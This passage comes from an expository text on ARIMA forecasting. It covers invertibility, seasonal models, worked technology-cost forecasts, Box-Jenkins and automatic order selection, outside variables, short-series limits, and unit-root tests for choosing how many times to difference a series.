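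Moving-average models are always stationary, but their shocks are not observed, so the forecaster has to calculate them from the data. In the MA(1) case each shock is $\varepsilon_t = y_t - c - \theta_1\varepsilon_{t-1}$, and the calculation has to start from a guess about the shock before the first observation. If that guess is wrong by 1 and $\theta_1$ is 0.3, the error shrinks to 0.09 after two periods and 0.008 after four. If $\theta_1$ is 2, it grows to 16 after four periods. A model is invertible when such errors shrink toward zero, so that past observations are enough to recover the current shock. For MA(1), this requires $\theta_1$ to lie between −1 and 1. The restriction loses nothing, since $\theta_1$ and $1/\theta_1$ produce exactly the same autocorrelations and the forecaster could not use the data to tell them apart anyway.

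### The full model

Let $w_t$ be the series after $d$ rounds of differencing. With $d$ = 0 it is the original series, with $d$ = 1 it is the series of changes, and with $d$ = 2 it is the series of changes in those changes. The ARIMA(p,d,q) model is

$$w_t = c + \phi_1 w_{t-1} + \dots + \phi_p w_{t-p} + \varepsilon_t + \theta_1\varepsilon_{t-1} + \dots + \theta_q\varepsilon_{t-q}$$

When $d$ is 1, the drift is the average of $w_t$, which is $c/(1-\phi_1-\dots-\phi_p)$. The drift equals $c$ only if there are no autoregressive terms. When $d$ is 2, a constant makes the forecasts follow a parabola, and automatic programs usually leave the constant out.

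Statisticians write the same model more compactly with the backshift operator $B$, which moves a series back one period, so that $By_t = y_{t-1}$ and $(1-B)y_t$ is the change:

$$\phi(B)(1-B)^d y_t = c + \theta(B)\varepsilon_t$$

Here $\phi(B)$ stands for $1-\phi_1B-\dots-\phi_pB^p$ and $\theta(B)$ for $1+\theta_1B+\dots+\theta_qB^q$.

Several methods from the previous sections are special cases:

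| ARIMA model | Equivalent method |
|---|---|
| (0,1,0) without a constant | Naive forecast |
| (0,1,0) with a constant | Random walk with drift |
| (0,1,1) without a constant | Simple exponential smoothing, $\alpha = 1+\theta_1$ |
| (0,2,2) without a constant | Holt's method |
| (1,1,2) without a constant | Damped trend |

Neither ARIMA nor exponential smoothing contains the other. Smoothing models with multiplicative seasonality or errors have no ARIMA equivalent, and many ARIMA models, including all the stationary ones, have no smoothing equivalent. Hyndman and Khandakar (2008), in *Automatic Time Series Forecasting*, call the belief that ARIMA is the more general family a widespread myth.

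### Seasonal ARIMA

The seasonal version, ARIMA(p,d,q)(P,D,Q)$_m$, adds terms that reach back whole cycles of $m$ periods. $D$ counts the seasonal differences, and $P$ and $Q$ count the autoregressive and moving-average terms at lags $m$, $2m$ and so on:

$$\Phi(B^m)\phi(B)(1-B^m)^D(1-B)^d y_t = c + \Theta(B^m)\theta(B)\varepsilon_t$$

A common model for monthly data is ARIMA(0,1,1)(0,1,1)$_{12}$. Multiplied out, it becomes

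$$y_t = y_{t-1} + (y_{t-12}-y_{t-13}) + \varepsilon_t + \theta_1\varepsilon_{t-1} + \Theta_1\varepsilon_{t-12} + \theta_1\Theta_1\varepsilon_{t-13}$$

Before correcting for its recent errors, the model forecasts January's value as December's value plus last year's change from December to January. If the data are in logarithms, adding this change is equivalent to multiplying December's sales by last year's ratio of January to December sales. For a firm that sold 200 units last December, 150 the following January and 240 this December, this forecast is 240 × 150/200 = 180 units.

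This model requires estimating only two coefficients and a shock variance, compared with sixteen numbers for monthly Holt-Winters. The practical difference is smaller than these counts suggest, because differencing uses up the first 13 observations, which serve much the same purpose as the starting level, trend and seasonal factors in Holt-Winters. Two years of monthly data therefore leave only 11 differenced values.

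A forecaster can take the seasonal and ordinary differences in either order and get the same result. *Chapter 9 ARIMA*, from a set of course notes, recommends taking the seasonal difference first when seasonality is strong, because the series may then need no further differencing.

### A forecast by hand

Suppose the logarithm of a technology's cost follows an ARIMA(0,1,1) model with a drift of −0.10 and a $\theta_1$ of 0.3:

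$$y_t = y_{t-1} - 0.10 + \varepsilon_t + 0.3\,\varepsilon_{t-1}$$

The latest value is 4.00, which is a cost of about $54.60. The model had forecast 3.90, so the last shock was 0.10. The best guess for any future shock is zero, but the last shock still affects next year:

$$\hat{y}_{t+1|t} = 4.00 - 0.10 + 0.3\times0.10 = 3.93$$

$$\hat{y}_{t+2|t} = 3.93 - 0.10 = 3.83$$

The forecast costs are $50.90 and $46.10. From the second year on, each log forecast is the previous one plus the drift. A random walk with the same drift would give log costs of 3.90 and 3.80. The moving-average term raises every log forecast by 0.03, and so every cost forecast by about 3%, because a higher-than-expected cost tends to be followed by a smaller deviation from the drift in the same direction.

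If the next observation is 3.88, the new shock is 3.88 − 3.93 = −0.05, and the forecast for the following year is 3.88 − 0.10 + 0.3 × (−0.05) = 3.765.

In the long run, a shock in this model changes the series by $1+\theta_1$ = 1.3 times the size of the shock. That corresponds to exponential smoothing with $\alpha$ = 1.3, outside the usual range of 0 to 1. Holt's method with the usual limits can reproduce a negative $\theta_1$, where part of each shock reverses, but not the positive $\theta_1$ in this model.

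The same reasoning gives the prediction interval. The variance of the error $h$ years ahead is

$$\sigma^2\left[1+(h-1)(1+\theta_1)^2\right]$$

If the standard deviation of one shock is 0.08, the 95% interval for next year runs from 3.77 to 4.09, or about $44 to $60. Ten years ahead, the standard deviation of the forecast error is 4.0 times that of one shock, compared with 3.2 times for a random walk with shocks of the same size. A modest coefficient therefore makes long-range intervals about a quarter wider, even though it barely changes the point forecast.

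### The Box-Jenkins procedure

The example took the orders and coefficients as given. Box and Jenkins proposed an iterative procedure for finding them. The forecaster transforms and differences the series, chooses candidate orders from plots of its autocorrelations, estimates the coefficients and checks the residuals for patterns. If any remain, the forecaster revises the model and repeats the process.

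**Transforming and differencing.** Forecasters usually take logarithms of costs and sales that change by percentages. They then difference the series until it looks stationary, often with the help of a unit-root test. Differencing more than necessary can add autocorrelation that was not in the original data. For example, if a series is pure noise around a fixed mean, each shock enters one change with a plus sign and the next with a minus sign, which gives the changes a lag-one autocorrelation of −0.5. Hyndman and Khandakar recommend as few differences as possible because extra ones worsen forecasts and widen prediction intervals.

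A plot of the autocorrelation function (ACF) shows the autocorrelation at each lag. A plot of the partial autocorrelation function (PACF) shows the correlation between values $k$ periods apart that remains after allowing for the values in between. In an AR(1) series with $\phi_1$ = 0.6, the autocorrelations are 0.6, 0.36, 0.216 and so on. The value two periods back is related to the present one only through the value in between, so the partial autocorrelation is 0.6 at lag one and zero afterwards. The pattern is reversed in an MA(1) series. With $\theta_1$ = 0.3, the autocorrelation is $\theta_1/(1+\theta_1^2)$ = 0.275 at lag one and zero afterwards, while the partial autocorrelations gradually shrink in size, starting with 0.275, −0.082 and 0.025.

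| Series | Autocorrelations | Partial autocorrelations |
|---|---|---|
| AR(p) | Shrink gradually, sometimes in waves or with alternating signs | Stop after lag p |
| MA(q) | Stop after lag q | Shrink gradually |
| Both kinds of term | Shrink gradually | Shrink gradually |
| Noise only | All near zero | All near zero |
| Needs more differencing | Start near 1 and shrink very slowly | Near 1 at lag one |
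| Differenced too often | Often near −0.5 at lag one | Negative, shrinking gradually |
| Seasonal terms | Spikes at lags m, 2m, … | Spikes at lags m, 2m, … |

Autocorrelations estimated from real data scatter around these theoretical patterns. Plots usually show a band of $\pm1.96/\sqrt{n}$, which contains about 95% of the estimates when the series is noise. The band is ±0.20 for 100 values and ±0.51 for 15. When a series has both autoregressive and moving-average terms, the forecaster could not identify p and q from the plots alone even if they were perfect, and has to fit several small models and compare them.

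**Estimating the coefficients.** Given a set of coefficients, a program can compute each shock in turn from the data. Suppose three successive changes in a log cost are −0.14, −0.06 and −0.09, the drift is −0.10 and the shock before the first change was zero. If $\theta_1$ is 0.3, the shocks are −0.04, 0.052 and −0.006, and their squares add up to 0.0043. If $\theta_1$ is 0, the shocks are −0.04, 0.04 and 0.01, and the sum is 0.0033, so zero fits these three changes better. The program repeats this for many values of the coefficients and keeps the ones with the smallest sum.

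This method ignores uncertainty about the earliest shocks, which matters in a short series. Maximum likelihood estimation accounts for this uncertainty, usually by assuming that the shocks follow a normal distribution. No formula gives the estimate directly, so a program starts from a guess, typically the least-squares estimate just described, and adjusts it until the likelihood stops improving. Wheeler and Ionides (2025), in *Revisiting inference for ARMA models*, show that the standard routines in R and Python can stop at a local maximum that isn't the highest, since the likelihood often has several. They address this by restarting the search from many random points, and they published software that does so.

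In *Likelihood Based Inference for ARMA Models*, an earlier version of their work, Wheeler and Ionides (2023) fitted sixteen models to yearly depths of Lake Michigan-Huron from 1860 to 2014 and compared them by AIC, which is AICc without its small-sample term. An extra coefficient cannot reduce the maximum likelihood, so it can raise AIC by at most 2. But when a third autoregressive term was added to a model with two autoregressive and two moving-average terms, the AIC from the standard routine rose by 3.9, from −36.9 to −33.0, so the routine had missed the larger model's maximum likelihood. With restarts, that model's AIC fell to −36.4. The error did not change the choice of model here, but errors of several units could change it in other cases.

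**Checking the residuals.** The residuals are the estimated shocks, and in a good model they look like noise. The Ljung-Box test combines their first $h$ autocorrelations into one number:

$$Q = n(n+2)\sum_{k=1}^{h}\frac{r_k^2}{n-k}$$

If the residuals are noise, $Q$ roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with $h-p-q$ degrees of freedom. A value too large for that distribution is evidence that the residuals still contain a pattern.

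Suppose a model with one moving-average term leaves residual autocorrelations of 0.30, −0.20 and 0.15. With 100 residuals, $Q$ is 15.8 and the p-value is 0.0004, so the model fails the test. With 19 residuals, which is what 20 yearly costs leave after differencing, the same autocorrelations give a $Q$ of 3.5 and a p-value of 0.17, and the model passes only because there is too little data to detect the problem. A combined test can also miss a single large autocorrelation. In an hourly electricity series from R Works' *Down a Rabbit Hole with ARIMA Models* (2025), the residuals passed a test over 48 lags with a p-value of 0.31, even though the plot had a clear spike at lag 23.

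**Revising and forecasting.** If the residuals have a spike at lag two, the natural revision is to add a term at that lag. Adding an autoregressive and a moving-average term together is risky because the two can cancel. Wheeler and Ionides give this pair of models:

$$y_t = \tfrac{1}{3}y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t + \tfrac{2}{3}\varepsilon_{t-1}$$

$$y_t = \tfrac{5}{6}y_{t-1} - \tfrac{1}{6}y_{t-2} + \varepsilon_t + \tfrac{1}{6}\varepsilon_{t-1} - \tfrac{1}{3}\varepsilon_{t-2}$$

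If both sides of an ARIMA equation contain the same factor, such as $1-\tfrac12B$, cancelling it leaves a shorter equation for the same model. When a program fits the longer version, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data equally well. The usual sign of this problem is a pair of large coefficients that nearly offset each other.

Once a model passes, the forecaster sets future shocks to zero and uses forecasts in place of future values, as in the worked example. The classical interval formula, like the one for exponential smoothing, leaves out uncertainty about the coefficients, as Farmer and Lafond note. It also leaves out the effect of trying several models on the same data, which tends to make the residuals smaller than future errors will be.

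### Automatic selection

Reading the plots takes skill, two experts can choose different models, and the work is too slow for a company with thousands of series. *ARIMA_PLUS* (2025), a paper on the forecasting tool in Google's BigQuery database, describes choosing orders as subjective and difficult, which it considers a significant barrier to using ARIMA. The tool uses an automatic procedure that Hyndman and Khandakar published in 2008 for the statistical language R. Much other software has adopted versions of this procedure.

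The procedure uses statistical tests instead of plots to choose the number of differences, because likelihoods are not comparable between series that have been differenced a different number of times. It then looks for the values of p, q, P and Q that give the lowest score. The 2008 paper used AIC as the score, and the current version uses AICc, according to the textbook section *8.7 ARIMA modelling in R*.

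Trying every combination would take a long time. Even with p and q limited to 3 and P and Q to 1, there are 480 seasonal models. Hyndman and Khandakar therefore search step by step:

1. Fit four starting models. For a series without seasons, they are ARIMA(2,d,2), (0,d,0), (1,d,0) and (0,d,1). Keep the one with the lowest score.
2. Try close variations, such as raising or lowering p or q by one, changing both together, or adding or removing the constant. For seasonal data there are up to seventeen.
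3. Whenever a variation has a lower score, move to it and repeat. Stop when no neighbour is better.

The program rejects models that are very close to non-stationary or non-invertible, and models whose estimation fails. It always returns a model, since the (0,d,0) model has no coefficients that could cause it to be rejected.

The stepwise search can miss the best model because it only moves to nearby models that score better, so it can stop at a local optimum. R Works ran two R packages on the same electricity series, and one chose ARIMA(2,1,1)(1,0,1)$_{24}$ while the other chose ARIMA(0,1,4)(0,0,2)$_{24}$. When the second package fitted the first one's model, the AICc was about 16 units lower than for its own choice, so its search had missed a clearly better model. Turning off the stepwise search produced a third model, whose AICc was still about 6 units higher than that of the first package's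 model. But the two packages' forecasts for the next 24 hours were almost identical, with root-mean-square errors of 4.97 for the first and 5.04 for the second.

Automatic selection is also poor at recovering the true orders. In *Success rates of automated ARIMA fitting* (freerangestats.info, 2015), Peter Ellis simulated series from an AR(1) process with a coefficient of 0.5. The program identified the process in 29% of series with 20 observations and in only 41% of series with 10,240. Some of the failures were trivial, such as adding an unnecessary constant. For a process with three autoregressive and three moving-average terms, the program never found the right orders in 5,000 attempts.

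Choosing the wrong orders does not always make forecasts much worse. The course text *5.8 Estimating the ARMA orders* simulated 100 series of 100 values from an AR(2) process with coefficients of 0.8 and 0.1. The program chose AR(1) for 71 of the series, leaving out the second coefficient. Ignoring a coefficient as small as 0.1 reduces forecast accuracy only slightly, and estimating it badly can reduce accuracy more.

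With seasonal data, choosing the wrong model can increase forecast errors much more. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula*, ran an automatic ARIMA program on two years of simulated monthly data with strong seasonality. The program chose non-seasonal models even though they had set the cycle length to twelve months, and in the worst case its errors were more than twice those of the best method. With four or more cycles of data, automatic ARIMA did well on series generated by seasonal ARIMA processes.

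The opposite failure is to find structure that is probably not there. One of Hyndman and Khandakar's own examples uses 55 yearly values of US electricity generation, from 1949 to 2003. The program chose an ARIMA(2,1,2) model with drift. Its forecasts, in billions of kilowatt-hours, rise by 1 in 2005, 127 in 2006, 15 in 2007, 106 in 2008 and 36 in 2009. Automatic exponential smoothing on the same data gives a steady rise of 52 a year. There is no obvious reason for electricity generation to grow quickly every second year, and the model has more likely projected noise in the past data forwards. A forecaster would notice this at once in a plot, but it would go unnoticed if the program ran on thousands of series and nobody plotted the results.

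*MetaARIMA* (2026) attributes poor model choices to relying on past fit and a rule-of-thumb search path. One alternative is to hold back recent data and choose the model that forecasts them best, but this takes much more computing and needs a series long enough to spare some observations.

### Adding outside variables

ARIMA models can include other variables, such as a price, a policy or advertising spending. Forecasters use the name ARIMAX, with the X standing for external variables, for two different models of this kind. In *The ARIMAX model muddle* on R-bloggers, Hyndman attributes some of the confusion to textbooks and software help pages.

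One version adds the outside variable $x_t$ to the ARIMA equation. With a single autoregressive term it is

$$y_t = c + \beta x_t + \phi_1y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $\beta$ is only the immediate effect of $x$ on $y$, and part of that effect carries over to later periods through $y_{t-1}$. If $\beta$ is 2 and $\phi_1$ is 0.5, a permanent increase of 1 in $x$ raises $y$ by 2 at first and eventually by a total of 4. The course notes *Dynamic regression and “ARIMAX” models* explain that the coefficient becomes even harder to interpret with more lags.

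The other version is an ordinary regression whose errors $\eta_t$ follow an ARIMA model:

$$y_t = \beta_0 + \beta x_t + \eta_t$$

Now $\beta$ has its usual meaning, the change in $y$ for a unit change in $x$. The ARIMA part models the autocorrelation that ordinary regression ignores. The lecture slides *10 dynamic regression* warn that ignoring it usually makes p-values too small, so unrelated series can appear linked. Technology series are especially prone to this because many of them trend steadily over the same decades.

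Either version needs future values of $x$ to forecast $y$. Suppose the log cost of solar modules depends on the log price of silicon with a $\beta$ of 0.3. If the silicon price turns out 40% higher than assumed, the error in log price is 0.34, and the module forecast is off by about 10% for that reason alone. An outside variable can therefore improve the fit to past data and still make forecasts worse. Intervals that treat the future $x$ as known will also be too narrow.

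The problem disappears when the forecaster knows $x$ in advance, as with public holidays, a planned price change or the date when a subsidy ends. It is smaller when $x$ acts with a delay. If patent applications affected sales three years later, the forecaster would already have the data for a three-year forecast. Even then, each variable adds at least one coefficient, and few technology cost series are long enough to estimate many.

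### How many observations are enough

The number of observations an ARIMA model needs depends on how many coefficients it has and how noisy the series is. A random walk with drift may give usable forecasts from ten low-noise observations, while a seasonal model of a noisy series may need hundreds. Textbooks often give a fixed minimum, commonly 30, but in Hyndsight's *Fitting models to short time series*, Hyndman writes that there is "no justification whatever" for this number. Hyndman and Kostenko also call published tables of sample sizes overly simplified.

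Hyndman advises having more observations than parameters and then testing the forecasts on held-out data. A very short series has no data to spare for this test, so Hyndman uses AIC or AICc as an approximate guide to one-step-ahead accuracy. These scores favour very simple models when data are scarce. When Hyndman ran the automatic procedure on 144 series from a forecasting competition, each with fewer than 20 observations, it chose a model with at most one coefficient for 127 of them.

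AICc can select a simple model even when the true process is more complex. For example, with 16 yearly costs, which give 15 changes, adding a moving-average term to a random walk with drift raises the AICc penalty from 5.0 to 8.2. The term must then reduce the residual variance by about 19% to be selected. If the true process is the ARIMA(0,1,1) model from the worked example, with $\theta_1 = 0.3$, the term reduces the variance by only about 8% on average, so AICc will usually leave it out.

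The plots are no better at identifying the model from a short series. The true autocorrelation of the changes at lag one is 0.275, well inside the band of ±0.51 for 15 changes. Even with about 50 changes, the estimate would fall outside the band only half the time. Telling an ARIMA(0,1,1) model from an ARIMA(1,1,0) model is harder still. If both have an autocorrelation of 0.275 at lag one, they differ mainly at lag two, where it is 0 for the first model and 0.076 for the second. Detecting a difference that small takes several hundred observations, more than any yearly technology series has. The candidates were hard to separate even with the 155 lake depths. The AIC was −38.4 for the best model, which had two autoregressive terms and one moving-average term, and −38.0 for a plain AR(1).

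Farmer and Lafond had this problem with their cost series, which they write were so short that it was very difficult to find the right amount of differencing or to distinguish between models. They add that an ARIMA(1,1,0) would be "far from implausible" for many of the technologies. They chose ARIMA(0,1,1) for all of them mainly because it is simple.

Their estimates of $\theta_1$ for individual technologies also show that a short series gives little information about $\theta_1$. For at least a dozen of the 66, the estimate is 1 or −1 to two decimal places, at the edge of the invertible range. It is 1 for ammonia, which has 13 yearly costs, and −1 for phenol, which has 14. Maximum likelihood is known to produce such extreme estimates in small samples. Because $\theta_1$ and $1/\theta_1$ fit equally well, the likelihood always has zero slope at 1 and −1, and in a short series noise can easily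 turn one of those points into a peak. An estimate of −1 can also mean that the series did not need differencing.

ARIMA(0,1,1) and ARIMA(1,1,0) give nearly the same forecasts for the next few periods. In the worked example, if the shock before the last one was zero, ARIMA(0,1,1) gives 3.93 and 3.83, while ARIMA(1,1,0) with the same drift and a $\phi_1$ of 0.275 gives 3.93 and 3.84. The choice of $d$ matters much more. If the cost always returns to a fixed trend line and was 0.10 above it last year, the forecasts are 3.80 and 3.70, about 12% lower in dollars than those from ARIMA(0,1,1).

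## What each method assumes about trend

ARIMA assumes that a series becomes stationary after $d$ rounds of differencing. A random walk with drift, for example, becomes stationary after one round. Nau's *Slides on ARIMA models* describes ARIMA as a class of models for series that "can be stationarized" by differencing, taking logarithms or deflating (removing inflation). Introductions to ARIMA often state that the series itself must be stationary, but that would rule out nearly every technology series, since costs fall and patent counts rise.

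Forecasters apply exponential smoothing to the original data, without differencing it first. But according to OTexts' *ARIMA models*, every exponential smoothing model is non-stationary, and most of those with a trend or seasonality would need differencing twice to become stationary. Both methods therefore assume something about how a shock affects the trend.

### Trends that return and trends that wander

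A deterministic trend is a fixed function of time, usually a straight line, with the data scattered around it:

$$y_t = a + \mu t + e_t$$

A stochastic trend moves with the data. In a random walk with drift, adding up all the changes since the start gives

$$y_t = y_0 + \mu t + \sum_{i=1}^{t}\varepsilon_i$$

Farmer and Lafond compare two models for the logarithm of cost, one with a deterministic trend and one with a stochastic trend, which differ only in the error term. Suppose a shortage of materials makes a technology 10% more expensive than expected this year. With a deterministic trend, the cost later returns to the trend line, at once if the errors are independent and over several years if they are autocorrelated. With a stochastic trend, the cost stays 10% above its old path in every later year.

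The choice between a deterministic trend and a random walk barely affects the error of next year's forecast, but it largely determines the error of a long-range one. If one shock has a standard deviation of 0.10 in log cost and the slope is known, the 95% interval around a deterministic trend with independent errors runs from 18% below the forecast to 22% above it at every horizon. The random walk's interval is the same for next year, but after 25 years it runs from 62% below to 166% above.

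A regression line can also understate the uncertainty in the slope. With 20 yearly observations and the same noise standard deviation of 0.10, the standard error of the slope is about 0.004 a year for the regression and 0.023 for the random walk. Ten years ahead, this uncertainty alone contributes 0.04 to the error in log cost for the regression and 0.23 for the random walk.

The textbook section *Stochastic and deterministic trends* fits both kinds of trend to yearly visitor numbers for Australia. Both give estimated growth of 0.17 million visitors a year, but the stochastic trend has much wider prediction intervals. Its fitted equation implies a 95% interval of ±0.36 million one year ahead and ±1.45 million ten years ahead, not counting uncertainty about the slope.

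*Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables* (2026) describes the distinction another way, in terms of forecasts. A deterministic trend is the forecast someone would have made in the distant past, because nothing that has happened since affects it. For a series with a stochastic trend, Beveridge and Nelson proposed in 1981 to define the trend as today's forecast of the distant future, which every new shock revises. A series of ordinary length is too short to check either forecast, though it can be used to check forecasts two years ahead.

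### How differencing and the constant fix the long-run forecast

The autoregressive and moving-average terms mostly shape the first few forecasts. After that, $d$ and the constant $c$ decide what the forecast looks like, as OTexts sets out:

| $d$ | Constant | Long-run forecast | Width of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | The mean of the series | Levels off |
| 1 | No | A flat line near the latest value | Grows roughly as $\sqrt{h}$ |
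| 1 | Yes | A line with a fixed slope, the average past change | Grows roughly as $\sqrt{h}$ |
| 2 | No | A line with the latest slope | Grows roughly as $h^{1.5}$ |
| 2 | Yes | A parabola | Grows roughly as $h^{1.5}$ |

A model with $d$ = 0 can follow a deterministic trend only if the forecaster adds time as an outside variable.

The two straight lines in the table respond differently to new data. With $d$ = 1 and a constant, an unexpectedly high value raises the starting point of the forecast but barely changes its slope, because the slope averages the whole history. With $d$ = 2, the same value also makes the line steeper, which adds to the error at every further step. In the simplest case, ARIMA(0,2,0), the standard deviation of the forecast error is 7.4 times that of one shock after five periods and 19.6 times after ten. For a random walk with a known drift, the multiples are 2.2 and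 3.2.

### The smoothing methods as ARIMA models

Simple exponential smoothing forecasts each value with the previous level, so $y_t=\ell_{t-1}+e_t$, and then moves the level by $\alpha e_t$. Subtracting the same equation for the previous period gives

$$y_t-y_{t-1} = (\ell_{t-1}-\ell_{t-2}) + e_t - e_{t-1} = e_t-(1-\alpha)e_{t-1}$$

This is an ARIMA(0,1,1) model with no constant and $\theta_1=\alpha-1$. The same algebra gives the other equivalences, with one more round of differencing for Holt's trend. Here $\beta$ is Holt's original trend parameter, not the product $\alpha\beta$.

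| Smoothing method | ARIMA model | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | (0,1,1) | $\theta_1=\alpha-1$ |
| Holt | (0,2,2) | $\theta_1=\alpha+\alpha\beta-2$, $\theta_2=1-\alpha$ |
| Damped Holt | (1,1,2) | $\phi_1=\phi$, $\theta_1=\alpha+\phi\alpha\beta-1-\phi$, $\theta_2=\phi(1-\alpha)$ |
| Additive Holt-Winters | (0,1,m+1)(0,1,0)$_m$ | Heavily restricted |
| Multiplicative Holt-Winters | None | |

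With the values used earlier, $\alpha$ = 0.5 and $\beta$ = 0.3, Holt's method is an ARIMA(0,2,2) with $\theta_1$ = −1.35 and $\theta_2$ = 0.5.

These equivalences show what each smoothing method assumes. Simple smoothing assumes a level that wanders with no tendency to rise or fall. Holt's method assumes that the slope wanders too, which is a much stronger assumption about a technology than the fixed slope of a random walk with drift. If $\beta$ is zero, the moving-average side of Holt's equation contains a factor $1-B$ that cancels one of the two differences, leaving an ARIMA(0,1,1) with a constant and therefore a fixed slope. The damped trend has $d$ = 1 and no constant, so it assumes that growth eventually stops.

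Additive Holt-Winters for monthly data corresponds to an ARIMA model with thirteen moving-average terms, all determined by three smoothing parameters. Gardner doubts that anyone would find such a model with the Box-Jenkins procedure. Multiplicative Holt-Winters has no ARIMA equivalent because it multiplies and divides estimates from past data, while an ARIMA forecast is a weighted sum of past values. Applying the additive version to the logarithms of the data gives a model that does have an ARIMA equivalent, but its trend is a percentage, whereas the trend in multiplicative Holt-Winters is an amount.

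Equivalent models can still give different forecasts, because ARIMA software has to choose the orders first. Gardner reports an experiment in which Hyndman simulated series from an ARIMA(0,1,1) process and used AIC to choose among three kinds of model, with and without a constant. The selected models had significantly larger squared errors than simple smoothing, which amounts to choosing the right model in advance.

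### One cost series, six forecasts

Suppose a technology's cost in five successive years is 100, 80, 64, 56 and 50 dollars. It fell by 20%, 20%, 12.5% and 10.7%. The average yearly change in the natural logarithm is $\ln(50/100)/4$ = −0.173, and the latest is $\ln(50/56)$ = −0.113. Here are six ways to extend the series:

| Method | 1 year ahead | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
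| Naive | 50.0 | 50 | 50 |
| Damped log trend | 43.5 | 31 | 27 |
| Last log change repeated | 44.6 | 28 | 16 |
| Log random walk with drift | 42.0 | 21 | 9 |
| Log regression line | 40.2 | 20 | 8 |
| Random walk with drift, no logs | 37.5 | −12.5 | −75 |

The damped forecast multiplies the average log change by 0.8 in the first year, 0.64 in the second and so on. Over five years these multipliers add up to 2.69, so the forecast is $50\,e^{-0.173\times2.69}$, or about 31 dollars. The multipliers can never add up to more than 4, so the forecast cost never falls below 25 dollars. The last forecast subtracts the average fall of 12.5 dollars every year, so it reaches zero in the fourth year and −12.5 dollars in the fifth, which is impossible for a cost.

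On the logarithms, an ARIMA(0,2,0) model and Holt's method with $\alpha$ = $\beta$ = 1 both repeat the last change. This treats the slowdown from 20% a year to 11% as permanent, while the random walk with drift treats it as noise around an unchanged average. The forecasts of 28 and 21 dollars differ because of these assumptions, and five data points are too few to show which is right.

The random walk and the regression line give nearly the same forecast but different margins of error. With uncertainty about the slope included, the 95% interval five years ahead is about 11 to 39 dollars for the random walk and 14 to 29 dollars for the regression. The damped forecast of 31 dollars falls within the random walk's interval but above the regression's. A planner who had only the regression would therefore wrongly rule out a cost that other reasonable methods predict.

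### Testing whether to difference

A series with a stochastic trend has a unit root, meaning that shocks affect it permanently and it needs differencing to become stationary. The name comes from the autoregressive equation in the previous section, which has a root equal to 1 for such a series. Unit root tests are meant to make the choice of $d$ less subjective.

The Dickey-Fuller test regresses each change on the previous value:

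$$y_t-y_{t-1}=\beta_0+\delta y_{t-1}+u_t$$

If the series is stationary, a fall tends to follow a high value and $\delta$ is negative. If it has a unit root, the level does not help predict the next change and $\delta$ is zero. The unit root is the null hypothesis, which the test keeps unless the data contradict it. *Autoregressive approaches to import-export time series I* (2015) explains that the regression also needs a time trend when the alternative is a series that is stationary around a straight line. That is the relevant alternative for most costs. The usual tables for a t-statistic do not apply. With 25 observations and a time trend, the statistic must fall below about −3.6 to reject a unit root at the 5% level, while an ordinary one-sided test would need only −1.7. The augmented version of the test adds past changes to the regression to deal with autocorrelation in $u_t$.

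The KPSS test, named after Kwiatkowski, Phillips, Schmidt and Shin, has the opposite null hypothesis, that the series is stationary. It adds up the deviations from the mean, from the first observation to each later one, and calls these running totals $S_t$. In a stationary series, positive and negative deviations soon cancel. In a wandering series, long runs on one side of the mean make the totals large. The statistic is

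$$\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{n}S_t^2}{n^2\hat\sigma^2}$$

where $\hat\sigma^2$ is an estimate of the variance that allows for autocorrelation. In an example from OTexts, the statistic is 3.56 for Google's daily share price in 2015, far above the 5% critical value of 0.463. For the daily changes it is 0.099, so one difference is enough.

The automatic ARIMA procedure differences the series until it passes the KPSS test. The usual version of the test checks for stationarity around a constant, so a cost that falls along a fixed line also fails if the series is long enough. The procedure therefore does not test whether the trend is deterministic.

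Both tests have low power on short series, so they often fail to reject a false null hypothesis. If deviations from a trend line shrink by 10% a year, half of a deviation remains after about six and a half years. Fifteen years of data then cover only about two half-lives, and the series looks much like a random walk. Because the tests have opposite null hypotheses, the Dickey-Fuller test tends to point to differencing when data are short and the KPSS test to leaving the series undifferenced, so a forecaster can get either answer by choosing the test.

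Even the settings of one test can change the result. For the logarithms of the five costs above, the KPSS test rejects stationarity with no allowance for autocorrelation (a statistic of 0.51) but not with an allowance for one lag (0.37). The critical value is also meant for long series. Farmer and Lafond relied on forecast accuracy instead of unit-root tests because their cost series were so short.

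### The harm from differencing too much or too little

Too little differencing makes forecasts return to a level the technology left long ago. With $d$ = 0 and no time trend, a stationary model of the five log costs would eventually predict the average of the logarithms, which corresponds to a cost of about 68 dollars. The forecast cost would rise only because earlier costs were higher.

Too much differencing treats temporary deviations as permanent. Suppose a log cost varies around a known trend line with variance $v$. A long-range forecast from the line has error variance $v$. A long-range random-walk forecast starts from the latest value, whose deviation from the line also has variance $v$, so its error variance is $2v$.

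Diebold and Kilian (1999), in *Unit Root Tests are Useful for Selecting Forecasting Models*, found this doubling in simulations with long samples. They generated series of 25 to 1,000 observations from a linear trend plus an AR(1) deviation, with an autoregressive coefficient from 0.5 to 1. They then compared always differencing, never differencing, and using a Dickey-Fuller test to decide.

The result reversed in short samples when deviations were persistent. With a coefficient of 0.9 or more, differencing gave better forecasts even when it was the wrong model. The model in levels has to estimate the coefficient, and in small samples the estimate tends to be too low. Occasionally it is above 1, which makes the forecast diverge. Diebold and Kilian describe differencing as insurance against these problems. When the coefficient was 0.5, the model in levels always forecast better.

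In Diebold and Kilian's simulations, using a unit-root test to decide whether to difference a series worked about as well as always differencing, or better, in almost all cases. For yearly data, they suggest testing when there are up to 70 observations, and beyond that only if the series is likely to be very persistent. Testing has almost no advantage over always differencing in a very short series, because the test rarely rejects a unit root and the series is differenced anyway. Differencing a yearly cost series once is therefore a reasonable default, though many such series have fewer than 25 observations, the shortest length simulated.

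With longer samples, differencing a series unnecessarily was a worse mistake than failing to difference one that needed it. *Forecasting unstable processes* (2006) reports simulations with at least 300 observations per model. When the series was stationary and its most persistent component decayed by 5% per period, differencing, which imposes a unit root, raised the typical error by 1% one step ahead and 46% sixty steps ahead. When the series had a unit root, failing to impose it raised the error by less than 4% at any horizon. Results were mixed for real quarterly data from Taiwan. Imposing a unit root raised the error twenty quarters ahead by 23% for GDP and 42% for wholesale prices, but it improved exchange rate forecasts, in some cases by 30% or more.

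### Structural breaks and saturation

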